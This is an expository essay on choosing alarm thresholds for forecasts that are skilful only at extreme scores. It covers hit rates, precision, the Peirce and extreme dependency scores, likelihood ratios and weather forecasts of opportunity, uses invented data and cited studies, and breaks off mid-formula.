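# When to act on early warnings from forecasts that are reliable only at extreme values

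## What an alarm threshold does, and what it means for a forecast to be good only at high values

An early-warning system monitors a measurable quantity and raises an alarm when it gets high enough to suggest that something bad is coming. Central banks watch credit growth for signs of a financial crisis. Aid agencies watch river forecasts so they can pay out money before a flood. Companies that run AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) rate the agents' actions for signs of misbehaviour. In some of these systems, a middling reading is hardly more worrying than a low one, but a very high reading is a good reason to worry. Whoever relies on such a system has to choose a threshold, the reading at which it raises an alarm.

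A warning system gives each case a score, and a higher score means more danger. The event is what the system warns about, and the base rate is the share of all cases in which the event happens. The system raises an alarm for any case whose score is at or above the threshold.

The blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein whose level tends to be higher in men with prostate cancer, is a familiar medical example. Doctors have used 4.0 nanograms per millilitre as the threshold for recommending a biopsy. *Integrating the Predictiveness of a Marker with Its Performance as a Classifier*, by Pepe, Feng and colleagues, uses data on 5,519 men who had biopsies, of whom 4.7% had a high-grade cancer. Here the PSA level is the score, a high-grade cancer is the event, 4.7% is the base rate and 4.0 is the threshold. A man at 3.9 and a man at 4.1 run almost the same risk, but doctors using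 this threshold would recommend a biopsy only for the man at 4.1, because they have to turn a graded reading into a yes-or-no decision.

An invented data set makes the arithmetic easy to check. Suppose that a predictor has scored 10,000 cases and that 200 of them turned out to be events, a base rate of 2%. Ranked from the highest score to the lowest, the cases look like this:

| Cases by score | Number of cases | Events | Non-events | Event rate |
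|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Next 400 | 400 | 40 | 360 | 10% |
| Next 3,500 | 3,500 | 40 | 3,460 | 1.1% |
| Bottom 6,000 | 6,000 | 70 | 5,930 | 1.2% |
| All | 10,000 | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |

### Four outcomes and the rates that come from them

If the threshold is set at the 500th highest score, the system raises 500 alarms. Events follow 90 of these alarms, which are hits, and the other 410 are false alarms. The 9,500 cases without an alarm include 110 events, which are misses, and 9,390 non-events, which are correct silences (weather forecasters call them correct negatives).

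The hit rate is the share of events that had an alarm before them (90 out of 200, or 45%). People in machine learning call it recall or the true positive rate. The false-alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of non-events that set off an alarm (410 out of 9,800, or 4.2%). Precision, which doctors call positive predictive value, is the share of alarms that are followed by an event (90 out of 500, or 18%). Precision is the figure that matters to someone who has just received an alarm, because the other two rates are calculated from cases grouped by whether an event happened, which that person doesn't know yet.

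Moving the threshold changes all three:

| Alarm on | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Correct silences | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 50 | 50 | 150 | 9,750 | 25% | 0.5% | 50% |
| Top 500 | 90 | 410 | 110 | 9,390 | 45% | 4.2% | 18% |
| Top 4,000 | 130 | 3,870 | 70 | 5,930 | 65% | 39.5% | 3.3% |

Lowering the threshold can only add alarms, so the hit rate and the false-alarm rate each rise or stay the same. Precision can rise or fall, though with any useful predictor it tends to fall.

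The false-alarm rate is easy to confuse with the false-alarm *ratio*, which is the share of alarms that turn out to be wrong, or one minus precision. The verification guide hosted by CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, gives a made-up year of forecasts in which it rained on 105 of 365 days, the rate is 15% and the ratio is 32%. The two figures differ much more when events are rare. The cut at the top 500 produces 410 false alarms, which amount to a false-alarm rate of 4.2% and a false-alarm ratio of 82%. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, mentions the boy who cried wolf and observes that most children have a low false-alarm rate simply because they seldom cry wolf. The villagers in the story presumably lost patience because of the ratio, since they noticed how many shouts were false and didn't count the times when there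 was no wolf and no shout.

Precision also depends on the base rate, unlike the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, show this with a classifier that has a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 40%. With ten events and ten non-events, it produces six hits and four false alarms, a precision of 60%. With five events and fifteen non-events, it produces three hits and six false alarms, and precision drops to 33%. The effect is larger at low base rates. If events in the invented data became ten times rarer, 20 in 10,000, and the cut at the top 500 kept its hit rate and false-alarm rate, it would yield 9 hits and about 418 false alarms. Precision would fall from 18% to about 2%. Precision measured on a test set with many events is therefore a poor guide to the same alarm's precision where events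 are rare.

### Skill

The share of cases a forecast gets right is the most obvious measure of its quality, but it is close to useless for rare events. In 1884 Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published three months of tornado forecasts for the country east of the Rocky Mountains. He had 28 hits, 72 false alarms, 23 misses and 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado, so 96.6% of his forecasts were correct. *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification* (Ebert and Milne, 2022) recounts that critics soon pointed out that never forecasting a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time. In the invented data, raising an alarm on the top 100 cases gives 9,800 correct answers out of 10,000, the same number as never raising one.

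Forecasters therefore look for skill, which is how much better a forecast does than a simple baseline, such as chance or a forecast that always gives the base rate. Grove Karl Gilbert, one of Finley's critics, asked how many hits a random forecaster would get with the same number of alarms. With Finley's 100 tornado forecasts, a random forecaster would get a little under two, so Finley's 28 hits were about 15 times as many as chance would give. By the same calculation, the invented predictor gets 25 times as many hits as chance in its top 100 (50 against 2), 9 times as many in its top 500 (90 against 10) and 1.6 times as many in its top 4,000 (130 against 80).

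There are many ways to turn this idea into a single number, and they do not agree. The Peirce skill score is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. The Heidke skill score takes the number of correct answers beyond what chance would give and divides it by the largest number beyond chance that anyone could achieve. Both are zero for guesswork and one for perfection. On the invented data they come out as follows:

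| Alarm on | Peirce skill score | Heidke skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Top 500 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Top 4,000 | 0.26 | 0.02 |

The Heidke score ranks the top 100 first, while the Peirce score ranks it last, behind a cut that raises 3,870 false alarms. Ebert and Milne argue that, of the skill scores in the literature, only Peirce's is adequate for rare and severe events, while the CAWCR guide warns that for rare events it depends too heavily on the hit rate. Peirce's score divides hits by the 200 events and false alarms by the 9,800 non-events, so one extra hit makes up for 49 extra false alarms. That trade-off may be fair for tornadoes but terrible for a warning that shuts down a factory. Every skill score has such a trade-off built in, whether or not the user wants it, which is a reason not to choose a threshold by maximizing one.

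The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold, from the highest score to the lowest. Guesswork gives a straight diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The area under the curve, or AUROC, is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for a perfect predictor, and it equals the probability that a randomly chosen event has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-event. For the invented data it is about 0.71, if the order of cases within each band is random. The curve's shape is more informative than its area, because a predictor with modest ability over its whole range could have the same area. Here the curve rises steeply to a hit rate of 45% at a false-alarm rate of 4.2%, then runs almost straight to the top right corner.

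### Skill that begins at a threshold

A predictor has threshold-conditioned skill if it tells cases apart well when their scores are above a certain level, but barely or not at all when they are below it. The invented predictor has this kind of skill. Among its top 500 cases the event rate is 18%, nine times the base rate, and the ranking still matters within that group, since the top 100 have a rate of 50% and the next 400 a rate of 10%. Below the top 500 the ranking is no better than chance, so a case ranked 600th is in no more danger than one ranked 9,000th. The predictor places 40 of the remaining 110 events in the first 3,500 of the lower 9,500 positions, and a random shuffle would place about 40.5 there.

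A low score still gives a little information. Learning that a case lies outside the top 500 lowers its chance of being an event from 2% to about 1.2%. A predictor with threshold-conditioned skill can miss most events. Here, 110 of the 200 events come from cases below the level at which the skill begins.

In the contrasting prostate example, Pepe and colleagues calculated each man's risk from his PSA level, his age, a physical examination and whether he had had a biopsy before. A plot of these risks from lowest to highest would be a flat line at the base rate of 4.7% if the predictor were useless. Instead, 39% of the men had a calculated risk under 2%, and 2.2% had a risk of 20% or more. Observed cancer rates matched the calculated risks fairly well. A low reading from this model is useful because it can spare a man a biopsy, whereas a low reading from the invented predictor offers very little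 reassurance.

Weather forecasters encountered something similar to threshold-conditioned skill in the 1990s. They run a model many times from slightly different starting points, and they hoped the spread between the runs would show how far to trust the average. Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, argued that even for a perfect set of runs the correlation between spread and accuracy need not be high, and that the spread is likely to be most useful when it is either very large or very small. The invented predictor, by contrast, is informative only at the top. They also pointed out that extreme values are rare, so it takes a long record even to establish what counts as extreme. This problem affects every predictor of this type.

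### Extreme scores and extreme outcomes

"Good at extremes" can mean that a forecast is reliable when the score is extreme, or that it performs well when the outcome is extreme. *Verification for deterministic forecasts of rare, binary events* (Ferro, 2007) uses notation that separates the two. A forecaster predicts the event when a quantity *X* exceeds a level *u*, and the event occurs when another quantity *Y* exceeds a level *v*. Precision is the probability that *Y* exceeds *v* given that *X* exceeds *u*, and the hit rate is the probability that *X* exceeds *u* given that *Y* exceeds *v*. Threshold-conditioned skill concerns high values of *X*, whereas much of the literature on extremes concerns high values of *Y*. When Baggio and Muzy (2026) study "threshold exceedances", for instance, the threshold is on the outcome, a weather variable at a particular site.

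Few studies test forecasts both when the model predicts an extreme and when an extreme occurs. Becker, van den Dool and Peña (2013), in *Short-Term Climate Extremes*, tested both using 29 years of monthly forecasts from an American climate model. They measured the correlation between forecast and observed departures from normal over all cases, over predicted extremes, and over observed extremes. For temperature in South America, the correlation was about 0.29 over all cases and around 0.5 for large extremes of either kind. Under a stricter test that held out some of the years, it rose from just over 0.2 to about 0.35. In North America, the correlation was higher for predicted extremes than for observed ones. These gains arise partly because large signals raise the correlation, and the typical error actually grew as the cases became more extreme. The model also missed many extremes. Its hit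 rate for unusually warm months in North America was 21%, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

Confusing the two meanings does the most damage when people judge a forecaster after a disaster. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes, each with a predictable part and a larger unpredictable part. An honest forecaster knows the predictable part and reports it. Another, whom they call the extremist, also knows it but always adds 2.5, or two and a half standard deviations of the outcome. Over all cases, the honest forecaster's mean squared error is 0.67 and the extremist's is 6.96. Over the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's error is lower, at 1.61 compared with 2.12. If the public checks forecasts only after disasters, it will therefore reward whoever always predicts disaster. An even cruder strategy works in the invented data,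 where a predictor that gives all 10,000 cases the top score has a hit rate of 100% among the 200 events.

Lerch and colleagues point out that the problem disappears if cases are grouped by the forecast value instead of the outcome value. This grouping reveals the extremist's bias, because outcomes fall below his forecasts by 2.5 on average at every forecast level. The bands in the invented data also group cases by forecast, as does any fair test of whether a predictor is good only at high values. Such a test collects every case with a high score, including those in which nothing happened, and counts the events.

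### At which score should someone act?

Lowering the threshold from the top 100 to the top 500 catches 40 more events and adds 360 false alarms, or nine for each event. Lowering it again to the top 4,000 catches another 40 events and adds 3,460 false alarms, or about 87 for each. That second step is hard to justify, because the bottom 6,000 cases contain events at practically the same rate. Anyone who would accept 87 false alarms to catch one more event has no reason to stop at 4,000 and might as well act on every case without consulting the score. The reasonable thresholds therefore range from the top 100 to the top 500, and the choice among them depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a miss.

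## Why some predictors are informative only at extreme values

The invented predictor was built to have skill only in its top 500 cases. In a real predictor, something must cause this pattern, and knowing the cause helps in judging whether a pattern in past data will last. Weather research offers two possible causes. A signal may have to be large to stand out from the noise, or the weather may be predictable only at certain times.

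### A signal large enough to stand out

Suppose that the wind speed at a site a few hours from now is the sum of a signal, which forecasters can work out in advance, and noise, which they can't. Baggio and Muzy analyse a model of this kind in *Forecasting rare exceedance events*. Signal and noise each follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and the noise has the same standard deviation, *σ*, whatever the signal. An event happens when the sum reaches a high level *Q*. If the signal is *μ*, the chance of an event is Φ((*μ* − *Q*)/*σ*), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*.

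This chance stays close to zero over most of the signal's range and then climbs steeply. The middle column below applies the formula to an event that happens in 1% of cases, with signal and noise equally variable:

| Signal (standard deviations from its average) | Chance of an event | Chance with an unrelated 1% risk added |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.001% | 1.0% |
| 0 | 0.05% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.1% | 2.1% |
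| 2 | 9.9% | 10.8% |
| 3 | 39% | 39% |

Without the added risk, 2.3% of cases have a signal more than two standard deviations above average. An event follows in about one in five of these cases, and they contain about 44% of all events.

The middle column still differs from the invented predictor because a low signal means a very low risk. Even at an average signal, the risk is only a twentieth of the base rate. The right-hand column adds a 1% risk from causes unrelated to the signal, which makes the risk nearly constant at low signals and hardly changes it at high ones. A predictor like the invented one can therefore arise when a signal competes with noise and some events have other causes.

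Rarer events have a higher *Q*. Noise alone seldom makes the sum that large, so the signal tends to be larger before a rarer event. In the same example (without the added risk), the signal averages 1.2 standard deviations above normal before a one-in-ten event and 2.4 before a one-in-a-thousand event, while it stays close to normal before non-events. Rarer events are therefore easier to tell from non-events.

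The next table shows what happens if an alarm sounds whenever the chance of an event is above the base rate. This rule maximizes the Peirce score if the probabilities are accurate. The Brier skill score compares the squared errors of the forecast probabilities with those of always forecasting the base rate. It is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for forecasts that do no better than the base rate.

| Event frequency | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Peirce skill score | Precision | Brier skill score |
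|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 82% | 24% | 0.58 | 28% | 0.25 |
| 1 in 100 | 89% | 16% | 0.73 | 5.3% | 0.12 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 93% | 10% | 0.84 | 0.9% | 0.05 |

Forecasts of the rarest events have the highest Peirce scores, but fewer than 1% of the alarms for a one-in-a-thousand event are followed by the event, because it remains improbable even after a fairly large signal. Baggio and Muzy show more generally that as events become rarer, the best achievable Peirce score approaches 1 and the Brier skill score approaches 0.

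Baggio and Muzy then used three years of weather records from southeastern France, with 278 stations for wind and 268 for rain, to forecast one to six hours ahead. They trained some neural networks only on whether the event had happened, and others on the measured wind speed or rainfall. For wind, the networks trained on measurements behaved as the model predicts. One hour ahead, their AUROC rose from 0.965 for the windiest 5% of hours to 0.982 for the windiest 0.5%. For rain, it barely changed, from 0.975 for roughly the wettest 4% of hours to 0.972 for the wettest 0.4%. Baggio and Muzy suggest that the inputs separate wet conditions from dry ones better than they separate moderate rain from extreme rain. If so, a high score from such a system is good evidence of rain but helps little in predicting how much will fall.

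The networks trained on yes-or-no labels did worse, especially for the rarest events, of which they had few examples. For rain six hours ahead, their AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.872, and their Brier skill score dropped below zero at the rarest levels. Discarding the measurements and training only on labels can therefore remove much of a predictor's skill at extremes.

### Forecasts of opportunity

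Weather forecasts lose most of their skill after about two weeks because small errors in the starting conditions grow. But some parts of the climate system change more slowly, and for a while they can shift the weather in a known direction. Mariotti, Baggett and colleagues call these periods "windows of opportunity" in *Windows of Opportunity for Skillful Forecasts Subseasonal to Seasonal and Beyond*. Forecasters call a forecast made during one of them a "forecast of opportunity".

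El Niño and La Niña are the best-known examples. The eastern tropical Pacific is unusually warm during El Niño and unusually cold during La Niña, for several months or more. This shifts tropical rainfall, which in turn shifts winds across much of the world. Another example is the stratospheric polar vortex, a ring of westerly winds that circles the pole in winter, high above the weather. About every other year, something disrupts the northern vortex, and it influences the jet stream below during the several weeks it takes to recover.

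*Enhanced long-range forecast skill in boreal winter following stratospheric strong vortex conditions* (Tripathi, Charlton-Perez and colleagues, 2015) compared forecast skill across different strengths of the vortex. The study sorted 22 years of retrospective forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) by the state of the vortex on the starting date. The vortex was very weak in 36 cases, with its winds at a standstill or reversed; very strong in 103, with winds in the top fifth of their usual range; and near normal in 199. Skill was measured as the correlation between forecast and observed departures from normal.

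In the first week, the state of the vortex made no significant difference. By the third week, the correlation for pressure patterns in the lower stratosphere over the Arctic was above 0.6 after both weak and strong vortices, and lower after normal ones. In the fourth week, both extreme states improved forecasts of the same pattern at the surface.

Temperature forecasts improved less consistently. After a weak vortex, skill in the fourth week almost doubled in eastern Canada and the Middle East but did not improve in northern Eurasia. After a strong vortex, skill did not improve in eastern Canada, and the slight improvement in northern Eurasia in the third week could easily be chance. Tripathi and colleagues had picked regions where the forecasts already reproduced the observed temperature pattern, so the gains are probably smaller in a typical region.

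Lowering the threshold for a strong vortex to include more cases reduced skill by most measures, as expected if only extreme states are informative. Very strong and very weak vortex states are both useful here, so a sensible score would be how far the vortex's strength is from normal.

Even a well-known source of predictability, such as El Niño, can give forecasts that score poorly when its signal is small compared with the noise. Breeden, Albers and Hoell (2022), in *Subseasonal precipitation forecasts of opportunity over central southwest Asia*, studied forecasts of winter precipitation three to six weeks ahead in a region that includes Iran, Afghanistan and Pakistan. For each starting date, their statistical model estimates *S*², the ratio of the predictable signal's variance to the noise variance. The expected correlation between forecast and outcome is √(*S*²/(*S*² + 1)), so a ratio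 of 0.1 gives a correlation of 0.30, a ratio of 1 gives 0.71 and a ratio of 4 gives 0.89. Because the noise is constant in this model, its windows of opportunity are the dates when the signal is large.

Expected skill, a score that combines El Niño and La Niña with other influences, picked out good forecasts better than the strength of El Niño or La Niña alone. The fifth of dates with the highest expected skill produced better forecasts three to four weeks ahead. When Breeden and colleagues instead picked the fifth of dates with the strongest El Niño or La Niña, skill in most places was statistically indistinguishable from skill on ordinary dates. A strong El Niño does make a good forecast more likely. Of the 269 days when the Pacific index was more than 1.5°C above normal, 117 were among the best fifth for forecasts three to four weeks ahead, 2.2 times as many as expected by chance. But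 some of the least promising dates in the record fell in the strong El Niño of 2016, perhaps because other influences cancelled its effect.

A state can also make an event more predictable in principle without improving a particular forecast, so the forecast itself still needs testing in that state. The Madden-Julian oscillation is a region of heavy tropical rain that travels eastward along the equator over 30 to 60 days, so its position today indicates where heavy rain is more likely in the coming weeks. In *Do subseasonal forecasts take advantage of Madden-Julian oscillation windows of opportunity?*, Specq and Batté (2022) checked whether ECMWF's forecasts of heavy rain were better in places and periods where past observations showed that heavy rain was more likely. By the second week, they were better in only a limited number of tropical areas, mostly in the western Pacific and Africa.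 Elsewhere the forecasts put the oscillation's effects in the wrong place, lost the signal or produced too many false alarms.

Such tests have little data. Mariotti and colleagues point out that restricting attention to windows of opportunity shrinks the sample, especially for rare events. With few cases and many candidate windows, forecasts will look skilful in some windows by luck. The same problem arises in finance, where the state of interest may be a joint surge in credit and asset prices.

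Forecasters also have to decide what to tell users outside the windows. One existing approach is to issue probabilities all the time and let them fall back to the base rate when there is no signal, so that users can ignore the forecast until it departs from the base rate. Mariotti and colleagues warn that the statistical adjustment behind such forecasts may keep the probabilities too close to the base rate during the windows, when users need them most.

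### Whether extreme outcomes are more predictable

Both mechanisms suggest that extremes should be easier to forecast, but many forecasters believe the opposite. Bódai (2014), in *Predictability of threshold exceedances in dynamical systems*, found studies claiming that stronger extremes are more predictable, less predictable, or either, depending on the case. Bódai then used a very simple simulated atmosphere to measure predictability by the shortest distance between the ROC curve and the top left corner of the plot, where the hit rate is 1 and the false-alarm rate is 0. The curve came closer to the corner for higher thresholds on the outcome, provided the data were grouped into bins of the best width. Bódai considered this typical but not universal. Other studies that used ROC curves also found stronger extremes more predictable, in subjects ranging from random processes to the attention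 that social media posts receive.

Squared error leads to a different answer. Sterk, Stephenson and colleagues (2013), in *On the predictability of extremes*, worked with 866 days of British wind forecasts, each consisting of 24 runs of the same weather model. They treated one run as the forecast and another as the outcome, which removes any error in the model itself. If *ρ* is the correlation between runs, the average squared error when the outcome *X* exceeds a threshold *u* is the sum of three terms:

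- (1 − *ρ*²) × the ordinary variance of *X*, which doesn't depend on *u*
- (1 − *ρ*)² × the squared distance between the average of *X* above *u* and its overall average
- (1 − *ρ*)² × the variance of *X* above *u*

The second term comes from regression towards the mean and keeps growing as the threshold rises. With a correlation of 0.8, when an outcome is 10 units above average, the forecast is on average 8 units above, a gap of 2. When the outcome is 20 units above average, the gap is 4. The third term can shrink if wind speed has an upper limit, but Sterk and colleagues prove that the total must rise once the threshold is high enough. In the London data, the total rose throughout.

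They add that a skill score might reverse the conclusion, and their formula shows that it can. For a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, the forecast's squared error over all cases is 0.40. A baseline that always forecasts the average has an error of 1, so the forecast removes 60% of that error. When the outcome is more than two standard deviations above average, the forecast's error rises to 0.59, but the baseline's rises to 5.75, so the forecast removes 90% of it. The forecasts are therefore less accurate but more skilful for these extreme outcomes, much as the American monthly forecasts were in the work of Becker and colleagues. However, part of this gain comes from choosing only extreme outcomes, which guarantees that a forecast of the average will have a large error.

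Whether larger extremes are easier to predict also depends on the type of random shocks in the process. Bódai and Franzke (2017), in *Predictability of fat-tailed extremes*, simulated processes in which each value depends on the previous one plus a random shock, and used the current value to predict whether the next would exceed a threshold. When the shocks followed a bell curve, ROC curves improved as the threshold rose. With fat-tailed shocks, where huge values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve, the ROC curves got worse before levelling off. When the size of the shocks grew with the value of the process, the ROC curves again improved as the threshold rose, even if the shocks had fat tails.

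Bódai and Franzke conjecture this pattern but don't explain it. A plausible reason is that one huge shock can produce an extreme from any starting point, so the current value gives little warning. If large shocks occur only when the process is already high, however, a high value does give warning. Anyone choosing a score may therefore want to ask whether disasters in the field usually build up or come from a single shock.

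In one of Bódai and Franzke's processes, the result also depended on how much detail the predictor kept. When the predictor was the exact current value, crossings of higher thresholds were more predictable. When it recorded only whether the value was above or below the median, they became less predictable, because the two-way split discarded the useful information about how high the value was.

### Scores that vanish for rare events

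Some of the pessimism about forecasting extremes comes from how the scores are calculated. Stephenson, Casati and colleagues (2008), in *The extreme dependency score*, examined 6,266 forecasts of six-hour rainfall at Eskdalemuir in Scotland. They raised the thresholds for forecast and observed rain together, so that there were always as many warnings as events. Under this rule, the hit rate and false-alarm rate of real weather forecasts both fall towards zero as events become rarer. The Peirce score is the difference between these rates, so it also falls towards zero. The Heidke score and several others do the same, which leaves good and poor forecasting systems with nearly the same score.

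This seems to contradict the rising Peirce scores in the signal-and-noise model, but the difference lies in the number of alarms. In that model, an alarm sounded whenever the risk was above the base rate, which for one-in-a-thousand events means about 100 alarms per event. Allowing only one alarm per event, with the same signal and the same noise, reverses the trend:

| Event frequency | Peirce score, alarm when risk is above the base rate | Peirce score, as many alarms as events | Extreme dependency score, as many alarms as events |
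|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.59 |

The last column shows the extreme dependency score, which Stephenson and colleagues propose as an alternative. If *p* is the base rate and *H* the hit rate, the score is 2 ln(*p*)/ln(*pH*) − 1. It measures how slowly the hit rate falls as events become rarer. When there are as many alarms as events, random guessing has a hit rate equal to the base rate and scores 0, while a perfect forecast scores 1. At Eskdalemuir, the score stayed nearly constant from moderate rain up to the heaviest, at about 0.65 for the British Met Office's forecasts and about 0.35 for assuming that the last six hours' rain would repeat. Stephenson and colleagues find this physically reasonable, since heavy rain often comes from storms that a weather model can predict, while light rain can fall almost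 at random.

The formula doesn't count false alarms, so the score is easy to inflate. In the invented data, it is 0.48 for an alarm on the top 100 cases, 0.66 for the top 500 and 0.80 for the top 4,000, even though the alarms added in the last step do no better than chance. An alarm on all 10,000 cases scores a perfect 1. Stephenson and colleagues therefore advise reporting the score with the number of alarms per event, which is 0.5 for the top 100, 2.5 for the top 500 and 20 for the top 4,000.

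## Measuring where a predictor has skill

The invented data came in bands, which made the predictor's skill at the highest scores easy to see. With a real predictor, an analyst starts with a list of past cases, each with a score and a record of whether the event followed, and has to work out whether the predictor has skill and, if so, at what score it begins.

### Event rates and likelihood ratios by band

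The analyst first ranks the cases by score, cuts the ranking into bands and calculates the event rate in each. Bands of equal size are convenient but often too coarse at the top. Cutting the invented cases into tenths would give an event rate of about 9.6% in the top 1,000 and between 1.1% and 1.2% in every other tenth. This would show that the skill lies near the top, but not that half of the top 100 cases are events. Narrower bands at the top solve this problem, but each contains fewer cases.

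The next step is to calculate each band's likelihood ratio, which is the share of all events that fall in the band divided by the share of all non-events that do. The top 100 cases contain 25% of the events and 0.51% of the non-events, so their likelihood ratio is 49.

| Cases by score | Share of events | Share of non-events | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 25% | 0.51% | 49 |
| Next 400 | 20% | 3.7% | 5.4 |
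| Next 3,500 | 20% | 35.3% | 0.57 |
| Bottom 6,000 | 35% | 60.5% | 0.58 |

Multiplying the overall odds of an event by a band's ratio gives the odds within that band. The overall odds are 200 to 9,800, or 1 to 49. The odds are 1 to 1 in the top 100, an event rate of 50%, and 1 to 9 in the next 400, a rate of 10%. The ratios are useful because they can stay the same when the base rate changes. If events became ten times rarer but events and non-events each kept the same distribution of scores, the ratios of 49 and 5.4 would give event rates of about 9% and 1.1%.

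A ratio of 1 means that a score in the band leaves the chance of an event unchanged. Both lower bands have ratios below 1, but they are practically equal, so the predictor has no skill at ranking the cases there. Skill therefore begins at the level where the ratios start to differ from one another, rather than where they pass 1.

Each ratio is also the slope of the ROC curve across its band, because the curve rises by the band's share of events and moves right by its share of non-events. The invented predictor's curve has a slope of 49, then 5.4, then a nearly constant slope after that. A straight stretch of an ROC curve means the predictor can't rank the cases there.

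A band's ratio differs from an alarm's, which pools all scores above the threshold. An alarm on the top 500 has a ratio of about 11, but a case that only just qualifies comes from a band with a ratio of 5.4. Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh (2019), in *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation*, report a long-standing confusion in the scientific literature between the ratio for an alarm and the ratio at a single score. In their example, a blood sugar test for diabetes has a threshold of 98 milligrams per decilitre. A reading of 98 or more is 12 times as common among people with diabetes as among healthy people, but a reading of exactly 98 is only 2.7 times as common. If a tenth of the people tested have diabetes, a positive result means a 57% chance of the disease on average, while a reading of exactly 98 means a chance of about 23%.

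Anyone who has the scores behind an ROC curve can calculate these ratios. But *Likelihood Ratio Approach and Clinical Interpretation of Laboratory Tests* points out that publications usually give only the graph, or only the area under it and a recommended cutoff.

### Two predictors with the same AUROC

The AUROC is the average hit rate over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%. In the invented data, the predictor has skill only at thresholds within the top 500, which cover false-alarm rates from 0 to 4.2%. The rest of the average comes from thresholds so low that hardly anyone would use them.

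Predictors with the same AUROC can differ in where they have skill. The original predictor has an AUROC of 0.71, and so does a hypothetical "even" predictor with modest skill everywhere. The even predictor's scores follow bell curves of the same width for events and non-events, but the average for events is 0.77 standard deviations higher. The next table compares the two predictors on 10,000 cases, counting events from the top of each ranking down to the end of each band.

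| Cases by score | Original: events so far | Original: likelihood ratio | Even: events so far | Even: likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 50 | 49 | 11 | 6.1 |
| Next 400 | 90 | 5.4 | 37 | 3.4 |
| Next 3,500 | 130 | 0.57 | 138 | 1.5 |
| Bottom 6,000 | 200 | 0.58 | 200 | 0.51 |

An inspector with time to check 100 cases would find 50 events with the original predictor and about 11 with the even predictor. The even predictor would find slightly more events if the inspector could check 4,000 cases.

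Some summary measures give more weight to the top of the ranking. *Complex Networks and the Drug Repositioning Problem* (2026) measures the area under the ROC curve only up to a false-alarm rate of 10%, on the grounds that comparing methods over a whole ranking is not very useful in practice. Over that range, the original predictor has an average hit rate of 41%, compared with 18% for the even one and 5% for random guessing.

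Another option is average precision, which is the precision at each event's rank, averaged over all events. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) divides it by the base rate, so random guessing gives about 1. The original predictor gives about 10 and the even one less than 3. Both measures distinguish the two predictors, but neither shows the score at which skill begins, so the table of bands is still needed.

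The choice of measure can change which model ranks first. *Variable and threshold selection to control predictive accuracy in logistic regression* (Kuk, Li and Rush, 2014) used patients' early symptoms to predict whether they would respond to treatment for depression. A clinician wanted to be at least 80% certain that a patient would not respond before switching treatments. The paper considered a criterion based on the AUROC "too global" for this purpose. It instead plotted how often the predictions were right against the share of patients who received one, which ranked the models differently. The method also makes no prediction for patients with intermediate scores, which would suit a predictor that is informative only at extremes.

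### Grouping cases by forecast

All the calculations above group cases by score. Judging forecasters only on the worst outcomes selects cases by outcome instead, which can reward exaggerated forecasts. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. In their simulation, a forecaster who always added 2.5 to the honest forecast did far worse than the honest forecaster overall but better on the largest 5% of outcomes.

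The honest forecaster does worse than the extremist on the largest outcomes because of regression towards the mean. Those outcomes, the top 5%, average about 2.06 standard deviations above normal. Only a third of the outcome's variance is predictable in this simulation, so the honest forecasts for them average a third of that, or 0.69, which is about 1.4 too low. The extremist's forecasts average 3.19, which is only about 1.1 too high. If the signal were much stronger, the honest forecaster would be more accurate on the extreme outcomes too.

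Even an ideal forecast of the average will be too low for outcomes chosen because they were high. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a given state of knowledge, raising the threshold for choosing outcomes either widens this gap or leaves it unchanged. Zhang and colleagues had found that three AI weather models underestimated record-breaking heat, cold and wind, with larger errors when records were broken by larger margins, and concluded that such models are structurally limited in forecasting unprecedented weather. Van Velthoven and colleagues reply that the growing error would be expected whether or not the models had such a limit.

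Grouping by forecast avoids the problem in past data, but competing forecasters could manipulate it if they know the rule in advance. In *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, Taggart (2021) imagines an agency that compares two rainfall forecasts, A and B, in cases of heavy rain. The team behind B sees A's forecast before issuing its own. If the agency scores only the cases in which at least one forecast reaches 20 mm, B's team can forecast exactly 20 mm whenever it expects that to beat A. If the agency scores only the cases in which A reaches 20 mm, A's team can avoid the comparison by never forecasting more than 19.9 mm.

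### Threshold-weighted scores

A threshold-weighted score includes every case but gives more weight to errors in the range of interest. It suits forecasts that give a whole range of possible values, with probabilities, for an outcome such as tomorrow's temperature. Let *F*(*z*) be the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most *z*, and let *y* be the actual outcome. The indicator 1{*y* ≤ *z*} equals 1 if the outcome is at most *z* and 0 otherwise. The threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score, or twCRPS, is

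twCRPS(*F*, *y*) = ∫ *w*(*z*) (*F*(*z*) − 1{*y* ≤ *z*})² d*z*

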